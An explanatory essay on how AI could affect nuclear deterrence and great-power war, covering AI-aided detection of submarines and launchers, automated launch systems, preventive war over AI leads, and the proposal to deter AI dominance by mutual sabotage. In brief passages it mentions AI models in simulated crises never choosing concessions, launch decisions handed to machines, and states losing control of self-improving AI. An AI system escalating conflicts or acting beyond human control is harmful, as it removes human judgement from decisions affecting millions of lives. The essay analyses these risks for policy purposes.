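Secure retaliatory forces may also make smaller wars more likely. If neither side expects the other to start a nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight a conventional one. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, explains that the stability from mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack can have harmful effects on conflict at lower levels. Theorists call this the stability-instability paradox. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart suggested the idea in 1956, and it later became associated with a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder.

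Suppose a government could gain 2 from a border war and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If it sees a 5 per cent chance of escalation, its expected nuclear loss is 5, so it stays at peace. If better-protected forces lower the chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss is 1, so it fights. The risk of nuclear war has risen from zero to 1 per cent, even though a border war is now less likely to escalate.

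In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the two countries fought for four days in May. India's air force struck deep inside Pakistan, in what Perry World House describes as a rare case of conventional conflict between nuclear powers. According to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), India also attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

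The fighting fits the paradox but does not prove it. India and Pakistan had already fought three wars by 1971, before either had nuclear weapons, so they may have fought in 2025 for the same reasons as before. The political scientist Paul Kapur has argued that in South Asia the danger of escalation itself encourages limited attacks, because it deters India from a full-scale response and draws in foreign mediators. The United States did announce a ceasefire on 10 May 2025, although India denies that American mediation produced it. Nuclear weapons may still have helped keep the war small. Pakistan lost its eastern half in 1971, and neither side attempted anything comparable in 2025.

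### Three nuclear powers

Perry World House doubts that the arms control of the Cold War, which involved two superpowers, can work for three nuclear "peers". One difficulty is that at most one of three nuclear states can have as many warheads as the other two combined. Let the states have a, b and c warheads, all greater than zero. If the first two each match their combined rivals, then a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c. Adding these gives a + b ≥ a + b + 2c, which is possible only if c is zero or less. If more than one state insists on matching its combined rivals, no treaty can satisfy them and the arms race has no natural end.

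All three can nevertheless have secure retaliatory forces. If each keeps 100 warheads on submarines that nobody can find, each can retaliate with 100 warheads however many the others build. Missiles in silos are less secure because the number that survive depends on the number of attackers. If each state has 400 single-warhead missiles, and each missile has Schelling's even odds of destroying its target, an attack by one rival would leave a state with 200 missiles and a joint attack by two would leave it with 100.

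A third power also makes it harder for two rivals to agree to keep their forces less ready to launch, because each would become more exposed to the third. Schelling also noted that a third party might provoke a war between two others with an attack of uncertain origin, a problem the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns had studied.

### The nuclear balance in 2026

The American wish to match Russia and China at once is already affecting policy. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend it partly to the war in Ukraine and partly to American concern that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads in early 2025, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, including retired ones.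 China's aims remain unclear. In July 2026 it tested a missile in the Pacific for only the third time, after tests in the 1980s and in 2024.

Other governments are also relying more on deterrence. In January 2025 President Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defences, now known as Golden Dome. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. Two months later, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a document at their five-yearly review, even though the chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

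These changes have not yet removed anyone's ability to retaliate. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's second-strike capability, despite American missile defences and the decline of some Russian forces. It describes the Burevestnik's effect as ambiguous. The missile could stay in the air for a very long time, so Russia could launch it early in a crisis to keep it safe, but the United States might mistake the launch for preparation for an attack.

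### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

After holding workshops with experts, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND warned in 2018 that AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040 without controlling any weapons. A state that believed a rival could use AI to find its hidden missiles might build more of them or keep them readier to launch, even if it was wrong. Some participants doubted that AI would become good enough to matter, and others expected adversaries to fool it.

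Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani returned to the subject in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They describe three ways to prevent retaliation: destroy the rival's weapons, stop its orders from getting through, or shoot down what it launches. They expect AI to help with all three but think deterrence will probably survive unless AI progress is extremely fast.

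Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines a dense network of satellites finding submarines with radar and lasers, and underwater drones then following them. The lasers could reach depths of 200 metres but would need clear weather. According to Winter-Levy, most underwater drones have short endurance and limited ability to communicate secretly, and covering even part of the ocean would require an enormous number of them. A submarine's owner could also jam sensors or use underwater recordings of submarine noise as decoys.

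An attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same time. Suppose a rival has ten at sea and AI gives the attacker a 95 per cent chance of locating each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is only 60 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, there is nearly one chance in ten that at least one submarine escapes, perhaps with as many as 200 warheads. But numbers offer much less protection to a country like Britain, which normally has one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol.

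In 1960 Schelling thought the US Navy had to look for better ways of detecting submarines but should hope that none existed, because the Soviet Union might discover them too. By the same reasoning, if AI made two rivals equally good at finding each other's submarines, both would have more to gain from striking first. Parity in AI would then make nuclear war more likely, unless AI helped both sides hide their submarines at least as much as it helped them search.

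Mobile missile launchers, which Russia and China use, are more exposed. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) argues that AI, together with sensors in space, drones and hacked phones, can now track many targets that used to survive by moving. Bracken compares this to the phone apps that car insurers use to work out who is driving. The comparison is imperfect because insurance customers accept tracking in return for a discount, while missile crews try to avoid it.

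Even a launcher that satellites have spotted keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in flight. Suppose it travels at 30 kilometres an hour, analysts need 30 minutes to find it in satellite images, and a missile needs another 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI removed the analysts' delay entirely, the area would shrink to about 700. A missile from a nearby submarine, which Pimpale thinks could arrive in ten minutes, would reduce it to about 80. But if the launcher drove twice as fast, each of these areas would be four times as large. (Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the real areas are smaller.)

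The defender's other options are also fairly simple. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or move the real ones at night and under cloud. These measures do not require AI as good as the attacker's, so a state can be well behind in AI and still protect its deterrent. Some options are dangerous, though. Launchers that move faster have more accidents, and a state that destroyed its rival's satellites to hide its launchers might appear to be starting a war.

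Even perfect tracking would not make the attack reliable. Leitenberg (2026) lists constraints on a disarming strike, including missile reliability, accuracy, timing and "fratricide", in which one exploding warhead disables others nearby. Nobody can rehearse such a strike against the real targets. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

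Strategists disagree about whether an attack must destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons to be useful. If AI enabled the United States to destroy 90 per cent of a rival's 300 warheads, 30 would remain, which most academic theorists think would be enough to deter an attack. But the US government has long tried to limit the damage the country would suffer in a nuclear war, and supporters of this policy see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On their view, the ability to destroy most of a rival's warheads could make American threats more credible, so the rival would have reason to fear even AI that was well short of perfect.

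### Missile defence

A missile defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop what remained of a rival's arsenal after a first strike. If it intercepts three warheads in four, 25 get through when 100 survive the first strike, but only 2 when 8 survive. A rival may therefore see even a modest missile defence as part of a plan to attack.

Defending against missiles has so far cost more than launching them. Winter-Levy says American missile defence plans could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse the attacker's cost advantage by automating the engineering and administrative work that makes military hardware expensive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, defence would become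 cheaper than attack.

That would be a hundredfold fall, whereas Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in military costs by the mid-2030s. At $1 million, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile. If the missile also carried ten convincing decoys at $10,000 each, the attacker would pay $1.1 million, and a defender who had to shoot at all eleven objects would pay $11 million.

Even the tenfold fall looks optimistic. Research and administration make up 50 to 70 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies Pimpale cites, so automating all of it would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Any further savings would have to come from production, which includes materials and physical labour. Pimpale does expect larger savings in defence work, because its security and paperwork are so expensive.

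AI might also learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data, and rivals could falsify that data by changing how their missiles behave in tests. A state that faced a perfect missile defence could still try other means of delivery, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

### Attacks on command systems

A state might prevent retaliation by cutting the links between a rival's leaders and their forces. The American system for nuclear command and communications has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some command bunkers in other countries lie 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct nuclear hit to destroy. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken these systems, and the hardest to assess from outside. He thinks a cyberattack might delay a rival's response long enough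 for the attacker to hunt down more of the rival's weapons.

The attacker would face serious problems here too. It could not test its software on the real network without seeming to start a war, and it would know little about its secret parts. It would also need long-term access, which the rival might discover, and the rival could use AI to find and repair its own weaknesses. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the commander opens it if an attack seems to have destroyed the country.

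Fear of such an attack could do harm even if the attack would have failed. A government that expects to lose contact with its forces may allow junior officers to launch, which protects its ability to retaliate but makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely. It also can't easily tell how much danger it is in, because a rival can improve its analysis of existing data in secret, even though others would see it covering the ocean with sensors. Perry World House expects armed forces to adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it, which offers some reassurance.

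### Warning and the time to decide

AI could also change how governments decide whether they are under attack. Better analysis of radar and satellite data might give leaders earlier and more accurate warning, and so more time to think. But Arms Control Today expects AI to shorten the time for human judgement, because it speeds up the war around the leaders. They may also trust a confident machine over their own judgement, or consider only the options it lists. (In Payne's simulated crises, AI models never chose a concession.)

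Even a very accurate warning system's alarms can often be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a real attack each day is 1 in 10,000, and the system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 10,000 such days, the system would give about ten false alarms and one real one. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm would still be as likely to be false as real.

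In September 1983 Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. An AI system might have reached the same conclusion if its designers had anticipated this kind of false alarm, but nobody can train it on real nuclear attacks between nuclear powers because there have been none.

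*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that having less time to decide could lead governments to delegate launch decisions to AI. Several nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have said that humans should keep control, but Arms Control Today points out that these countries have no agreed definitions or means of enforcement. Human control could also be merely formal, for example if a person had only two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation.

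### Threats to hand the decision to a machine

A government might give up some control over whether a nuclear war starts in order to make its threats more credible. Starting a nuclear war with a rival that can retaliate would be irrational, so the rival may not believe a threat to do so. Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, in which a state deliberately creates a risk of war that it cannot fully control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that an automated launch system could make such a threat more credible, because it would carry out the threat even if the government no longer wanted to.

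They tested the idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones, and participants were more willing to give in to them. All three studies found some evidence that automation made an explicit threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent. Automated threats also had a drawback for Russia, because members of the public who read them supported military spending more than those who read a vague threat. The public, but not the members of parliament, thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely.

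Real threats would be harder to believe than those in the experiments. A government would have to convince its rival that the system was on and that nobody would turn it off at the last moment, and the government would have good reason to lie about both.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not contact the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. The Soviet government kept the system secret, so the system could not make Soviet threats more credible. Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, later said its purpose was to prevent hasty decisions, since leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait when a warning was uncertain. Automation of this kind may make a first strike less tempting, provided the system acts only after nuclear weapons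 have exploded and a person still decides whether to launch.

An automated system that launches on warning without human approval has the opposite effect, and parity makes it worse. If two rivals each had one, neither could back down in a crisis, and a mistake by either system could set off both. If each system had a 1 per cent chance of a false launch per year, the chance of at least one false launch within 20 years would be 33 per cent.

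## Rapid shifts in AI power and the incentive to attack early

A government that expects a rival to be much stronger in a few years may prefer to start a war while it still has a fair chance of winning, even if it is sure the rival is not about to attack. Political scientists call this preventive war. Advanced AI could create the same motive if it let one state quickly become much stronger than another.

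### Rising and declining states

Organski based his power transition theory on the fact that countries industrialise at different times and grow at different rates. He argued that a dominant state arranges the international order to suit itself, and that a country that industrialises later has little say in that order and may resent it. He expected war to be most likely when such a country became as powerful as the dominant state, and expected the rising country to start it.

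However, the declining state has more reason to attack early than the rising challenger, whose odds improve every year it waits. A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

In 1914 German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and threaten Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but both sides could foresee that a stronger Russia would be tempted to demand more, because Austria-Hungary would have to accept more. Fearon argues that a declining state may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

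Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria-Hungary punish Serbia, but fear of decline made them more willing to risk war if Russia did not.

### When it pays to attack early

Fearon's bargaining model can show when such fears lead to war. Suppose A is rising and B is declining. They divide benefits worth 1 every year, and each values next year's benefits at δ times this year's. A would win a war with probability p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. War is final, so the winner takes all the benefits for good. Fighting costs B an amount c that year and every year after. (Fearon counts the cost as a single lump sum, which gives the same condition in another form.)

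Receiving 1 every year is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). If B attacks now, it can therefore expect

(1 − p₁ − c)/(1 − δ).

If B waits, A will use its new strength next year to demand as much as B would rather give up than fight for. That leaves B with 1 − p₂ − c a year. A cannot credibly promise to take less, so the most it can do to prevent a war is to give B all of this year's benefits. B can then expect

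1 + δ(1 − p₂ − c)/(1 − δ).

B attacks if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and simplifying gives the condition for preventive war:

δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)c.

The table sets δ at 0.9, which makes a benefit of 1 a year worth 10 in total.

| A's chance of winning, now and later | B's yearly cost of war | B's value from attacking | B's best value from waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
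| 0.5, then 0.55 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 0.5, then 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 0.1, then 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 4.6 | War |
| 0.5, then 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |

In the second row, the two states are equally strong today, but B attacks because it does not expect the equality to last. In the third, B is far stronger and attacks because it expects A to catch up. An expected shift into or out of military parity can therefore prompt an attack.

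In the last row, war has a higher cost. The formula no longer applies, because p₂ + c is greater than 1 and A cannot take more than everything. B still does better by accepting this year's concession than by attacking, even though it would lose all its benefits from next year on. If the cost exceeds 1 − p₁ (0.5 here), as it easily could in a nuclear war, attacking is worse for B than getting nothing for ever.

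### Why speed matters

Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight yearly steps of 0.05 instead of all at once, with the cost of war at 0.1. A can now keep the peace by giving B 85 per cent of the benefits in the first year and 5 percentage points less each following year, until A has finished growing and takes everything. B loses as much power as it would in a sudden shift, but A can compensate B each year for the next year's loss.

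Powell (2006) generalised this result in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the surplus the two sides can share by staying at peace. Powell showed that first-strike advantages can cause war in the same way, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first.

How large a shift in power must be to make B attack also depends on who sets the terms afterwards. In Fearon's model, A makes the demands and keeps the whole gain from avoiding war, whereas in Powell's, B, the declining state, makes the offers and keeps that gain. If each side loses 0.1 a year from war, A's chance of winning would have to jump from 0.5 to about 0.77 before B attacked in Powell's model, compared with about 0.57 in Fearon's.

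Powell also describes a cause of war that requires no shift in power. Suppose two equal states each receive 0.5 a year but have to spend 0.15 on arms to deter each other, leaving each with 0.35. If victory would end the need to arm, a war that costs 0.1 a year is worth 0.4 to each, so both would rather fight. A balance of power may fail because it is too expensive to maintain, which is a concern if rivals have to keep matching each other's AI spending.

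### Secret progress

Both states in Fearon's model can see the shift in power coming. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts result from military investments, which a state may be able to hide. In their model, peace holds when investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters states from investing. When a state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building one.

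Suppose A and B are equally strong and share the benefits equally. B's half is worth 5 in total, unless A has a secret project that will let it take everything from next year, in which case B gets only this year's 0.5. Attacking now is worth 4 to B, so B attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret project is above 22 per cent. If B's estimates are accurate and it attacks whenever the chance is 25 per cent, three in four of those attacks will be on rivals with no secret project. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it feared that Iraq had an active nuclear weapons programme, but Iraq had none.

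Rival governments have good reason to be unsure how capable the strongest AI systems are. AI capabilities are hard to measure, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, and the strongest systems may also be secret. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones.

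Espionage may reduce this uncertainty. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American AI policy institute IAPS, predicts that China will follow American progress closely, because American security probably isn't good enough to prevent it. China might still draw the wrong conclusion. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that the present approach to AI can lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

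Better information could also fail to calm a rival if it revealed a sudden jump in AI power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Debs and Monteiro's model supports her view of openness, but the condition for preventive war weakens her case for speed because a faster shift leaves less time for compensation. In another chapter, Miles Brundage also considers speed dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety.

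*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues instead that intelligence on a rival's AI will be too unreliable to justify a war, especially since there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Whether uncertainty restrains or provokes a government depends largely on how much it would lose by fighting. If B lost 0.3 a year by fighting, instead of the 0.1 in the example above, it would attack only if it was at least two-thirds sure that the secret project existed.

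### How AI research could widen a lead

AI companies already use AI to improve AI. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If AI eventually did most of this work, each improvement would help to produce the next, and the country with the best models would also have the best researchers, because the models would be doing the research.

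*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think that once AI can do AI research by itself, even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. They also expect AI to overcome shortages of computing power by designing better chips and speeding up their production.

Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If the capability of their AI, by some measure, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable. The follower still reaches every level six months later, so the lead is not permanent unless the leader uses it to stop the follower or slow it down. The follower could also shorten the delay by stealing or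 copying the leader's work.

Nobody knows whether progress will accelerate this much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey is evidence only of what experts expected, but a government that shares the expectation may act on it.

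### What a decisive strategic advantage would require

A country with far better AI would not necessarily have a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Against a nuclear power, that would require a nearly perfect first strike, a nearly perfect defence, or some combination of the two.

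In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI can provide either. A state that feared for its deterrent could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's country or hide them in the sea. He also doubts that economic growth would help much, since even a country as small and poor as North Korea can deter an invasion with nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, which the side willing to run the greater risk may win.

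If Fearon is right, AI would not make a country nearly certain to conquer a nuclear rival, and trying would still bring enormous losses. His argument is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. He also accepts that a state with better AI might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power.

A rival could fear such an advantage even if it is impossible. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments might take extreme action if they believed American AI threatened their survival. An American promise of restraint might not reassure them, because a government that keeps its word today may behave differently once it is much more powerful or has new leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises exploring how the US government might respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would favour whoever developed it first recommended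 more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

### The American lead over China

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index, which combines many AI tests, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a six-month lag would amount to about 7 points. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 5 points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

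These scores show that AI is improving quickly, but they don't measure military strength. They also leave out unreleased models, so the gap between the countries' best systems could be larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones.

The American lead in chips is wider, at about five to one in May 2025 by Segal's figures. Chinese companies have partly made up for this by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That month, the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely lost access to chips abroad.

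A lead of a few months at today's pace does not resemble the model's sudden jump in power. But export controls could make the future shift larger, and Beijing can see them in advance, unlike a secret breakthrough. If the controls work, China has less reason to expect to catch up by waiting.

### How quickly AI becomes power

The military balance may change much more slowly than AI models do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of strategy is open-ended, because nobody can verify a plan for a great-power war without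 fighting one.

Fearon makes a similar argument about weapons. An AI system might devise a better way to use swarms of drones, but a country would still have to build the factories, and its armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about training and supply. He suspects that the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry more efficient. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks AGI would take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces. China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first if it expected to be better at using it.

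There is some historical precedent for both slow and rapid change. The first power stations opened in 1882, but American factories took about forty years to become much more productive by using electric motors, largely because they had to reorganise their buildings and work. In contrast, less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the bombing of Hiroshima. When governments fear losing a war, they can move much faster than businesses usually do.

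The current evidence for rapid change comes mainly from software. Anthropic's figures suggest that an organisation can hand a large share of its research to AI within six months, but an AI company faces unusually few obstacles to doing so. A navy cannot replace its ships that quickly, whereas cyberattacks don't require shipyards or new factories, so AI could change the balance of cyber power much sooner. For most other kinds of military power, the evidence suggests a slower shift, which would give rivals more time to adjust and bargain.

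### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

Writers who start from the same theory disagree about how likely war is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider war unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

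One possible reason, based on the model, is that a state with a monopoly may be much stronger than its rival when it attacks, so it has a better chance of winning and can accept greater losses. A state that is already behind has to attack a stronger opponent.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and expected the Soviet Union to end it, but did not attack. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe. The CIA also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949 it thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Preventive strikes have been more tempting against weaker targets, such as the unfinished Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981.

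The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes a deliberate war over AI hard to imagine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and that an attack might not destroy a rival's AI programme. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Leaders might accept a similar risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

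The incentive to attack early could also make governments less cautious in a crisis that began over something else, as it did the German government in 1914. Taiwan is the most obvious place for this to happen, because China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government that expected to be much weaker in two years would have less reason to back down there.

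## Sabotage threats and verified limits as ways to keep a balance

A government that fears falling permanently behind in AI has options besides war and surrender. It can threaten to sabotage its rival's most dangerous projects, or the two can agree to limit such projects and let each other check compliance. A state that is ahead can also try to convince others that it would not use its lead to destroy them.

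### The case for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that might achieve it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before taking charge of AI at Meta. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each side's ability to retaliate deters the other from a nuclear attack.

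The argument has four premises: a state will see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to its survival, it can detect the bid, it can disrupt the bid and is willing to accept the consequences, and both states know all this about each other. The conclusion is that neither state will make such a bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a bid for dominance would threaten other states whether it succeeded or failed. A state that controlled a superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, while a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

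The sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and then covert interference, such as stealing a model or quietly spoiling its training. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next. Physical attacks on the same targets would follow, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

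They think this kind of deterrence already exists in rough form because large data centres are hard to protect. They estimate that burying one deep underground would add several years to its construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage it.

They think the arrangement needs upkeep, however. They want rivals to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and leave the centres unfortified. They compare leaving them unfortified to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for better verification, and do not want it to last for decades.

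### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is fairly loose, as Wildeford and Delaney show in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that might lead to dominance |
| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar can detect missiles | Rivals can see data centres, but not always what runs on them |
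| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Disables the project |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Both sides' cities | Both sides' AI projects |
| How well governments understand it | Well, after decades of practice | Not yet widely |

Because sabotage only takes away what a state was trying to build, it has to be much more reliable than retaliation to deter that state. Suppose a state would gain a net 100 from dominance and lose 10 from a failed attempt. If sabotage stops nine attempts in ten, the state can expect to gain 10 and lose 9, so it is still worth trying. Sabotage has to succeed about 91 per cent of the time to deter the state. If failure instead meant a nuclear attack and a loss of 1,000, a 10 per cent chance of failure would be enough to deter it.

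Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a similar objection in a 2025 essay. A state loses about as much by giving up its superintelligence project as by having a rival wreck it, so it has little to lose by carrying on.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that nuclear retaliation is the wrong standard. They describe MAIM as a form of pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. On this view, sabotage does not need to deter a rival completely, because it can also slow the rival down, and defending against sabotage leaves the rival less money for research. But this defence gives up part of MAIM's appeal, which is that nobody has to attack if the threat deters. If sabotage only delays rivals, states may have to attack each other's projects repeatedly.

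### Whether a rival would feel threatened enough

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They put China only about six months behind the United States and think it could very probably steal a leading American model if it wanted to. In his 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and at different times in different fields, so that no state could impose its will at a single moment. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition in much the same way.

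Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI took over AI research. Most leading companies are planning for this, and a government cannot base its security on the hope that they are wrong.

The premise depends on what leaders believe, so it could hold even if Mazarr's forecast is right. He accepts that leaders who expected a sudden shift might act on that expectation, but sees no sign so far that either government does. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on a rival's AI and prepare attacks on it, but preparing an attack is a much smaller step than ordering one.

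They also mention a danger that is often missed in two-country accounts. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### Detecting a bid for dominance

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), warns that states may watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with far less infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior American officials said it had surprised them.

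A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it. They have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, often at more than one site.

Arnold fears that a state might sabotage a harmless project or miss a real bid for dominance. Suppose 10 of 200 large AI projects are real bids, and a state's intelligence agencies catch 80 per cent of these but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless projects. They would flag 8 real bids and 19 harmless projects. If the state sabotaged every flagged project, most of the sabotaged projects would be harmless, and the two real bids its agencies missed would still go ahead.

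More spying would reduce these errors but could increase tension. A government that finds a foreign agent in its best laboratory cannot easily tell whether the agent came to measure its progress or steal its technology. A state that is ahead also has a reason to plant false evidence that it is behind, to protect itself from sabotage.

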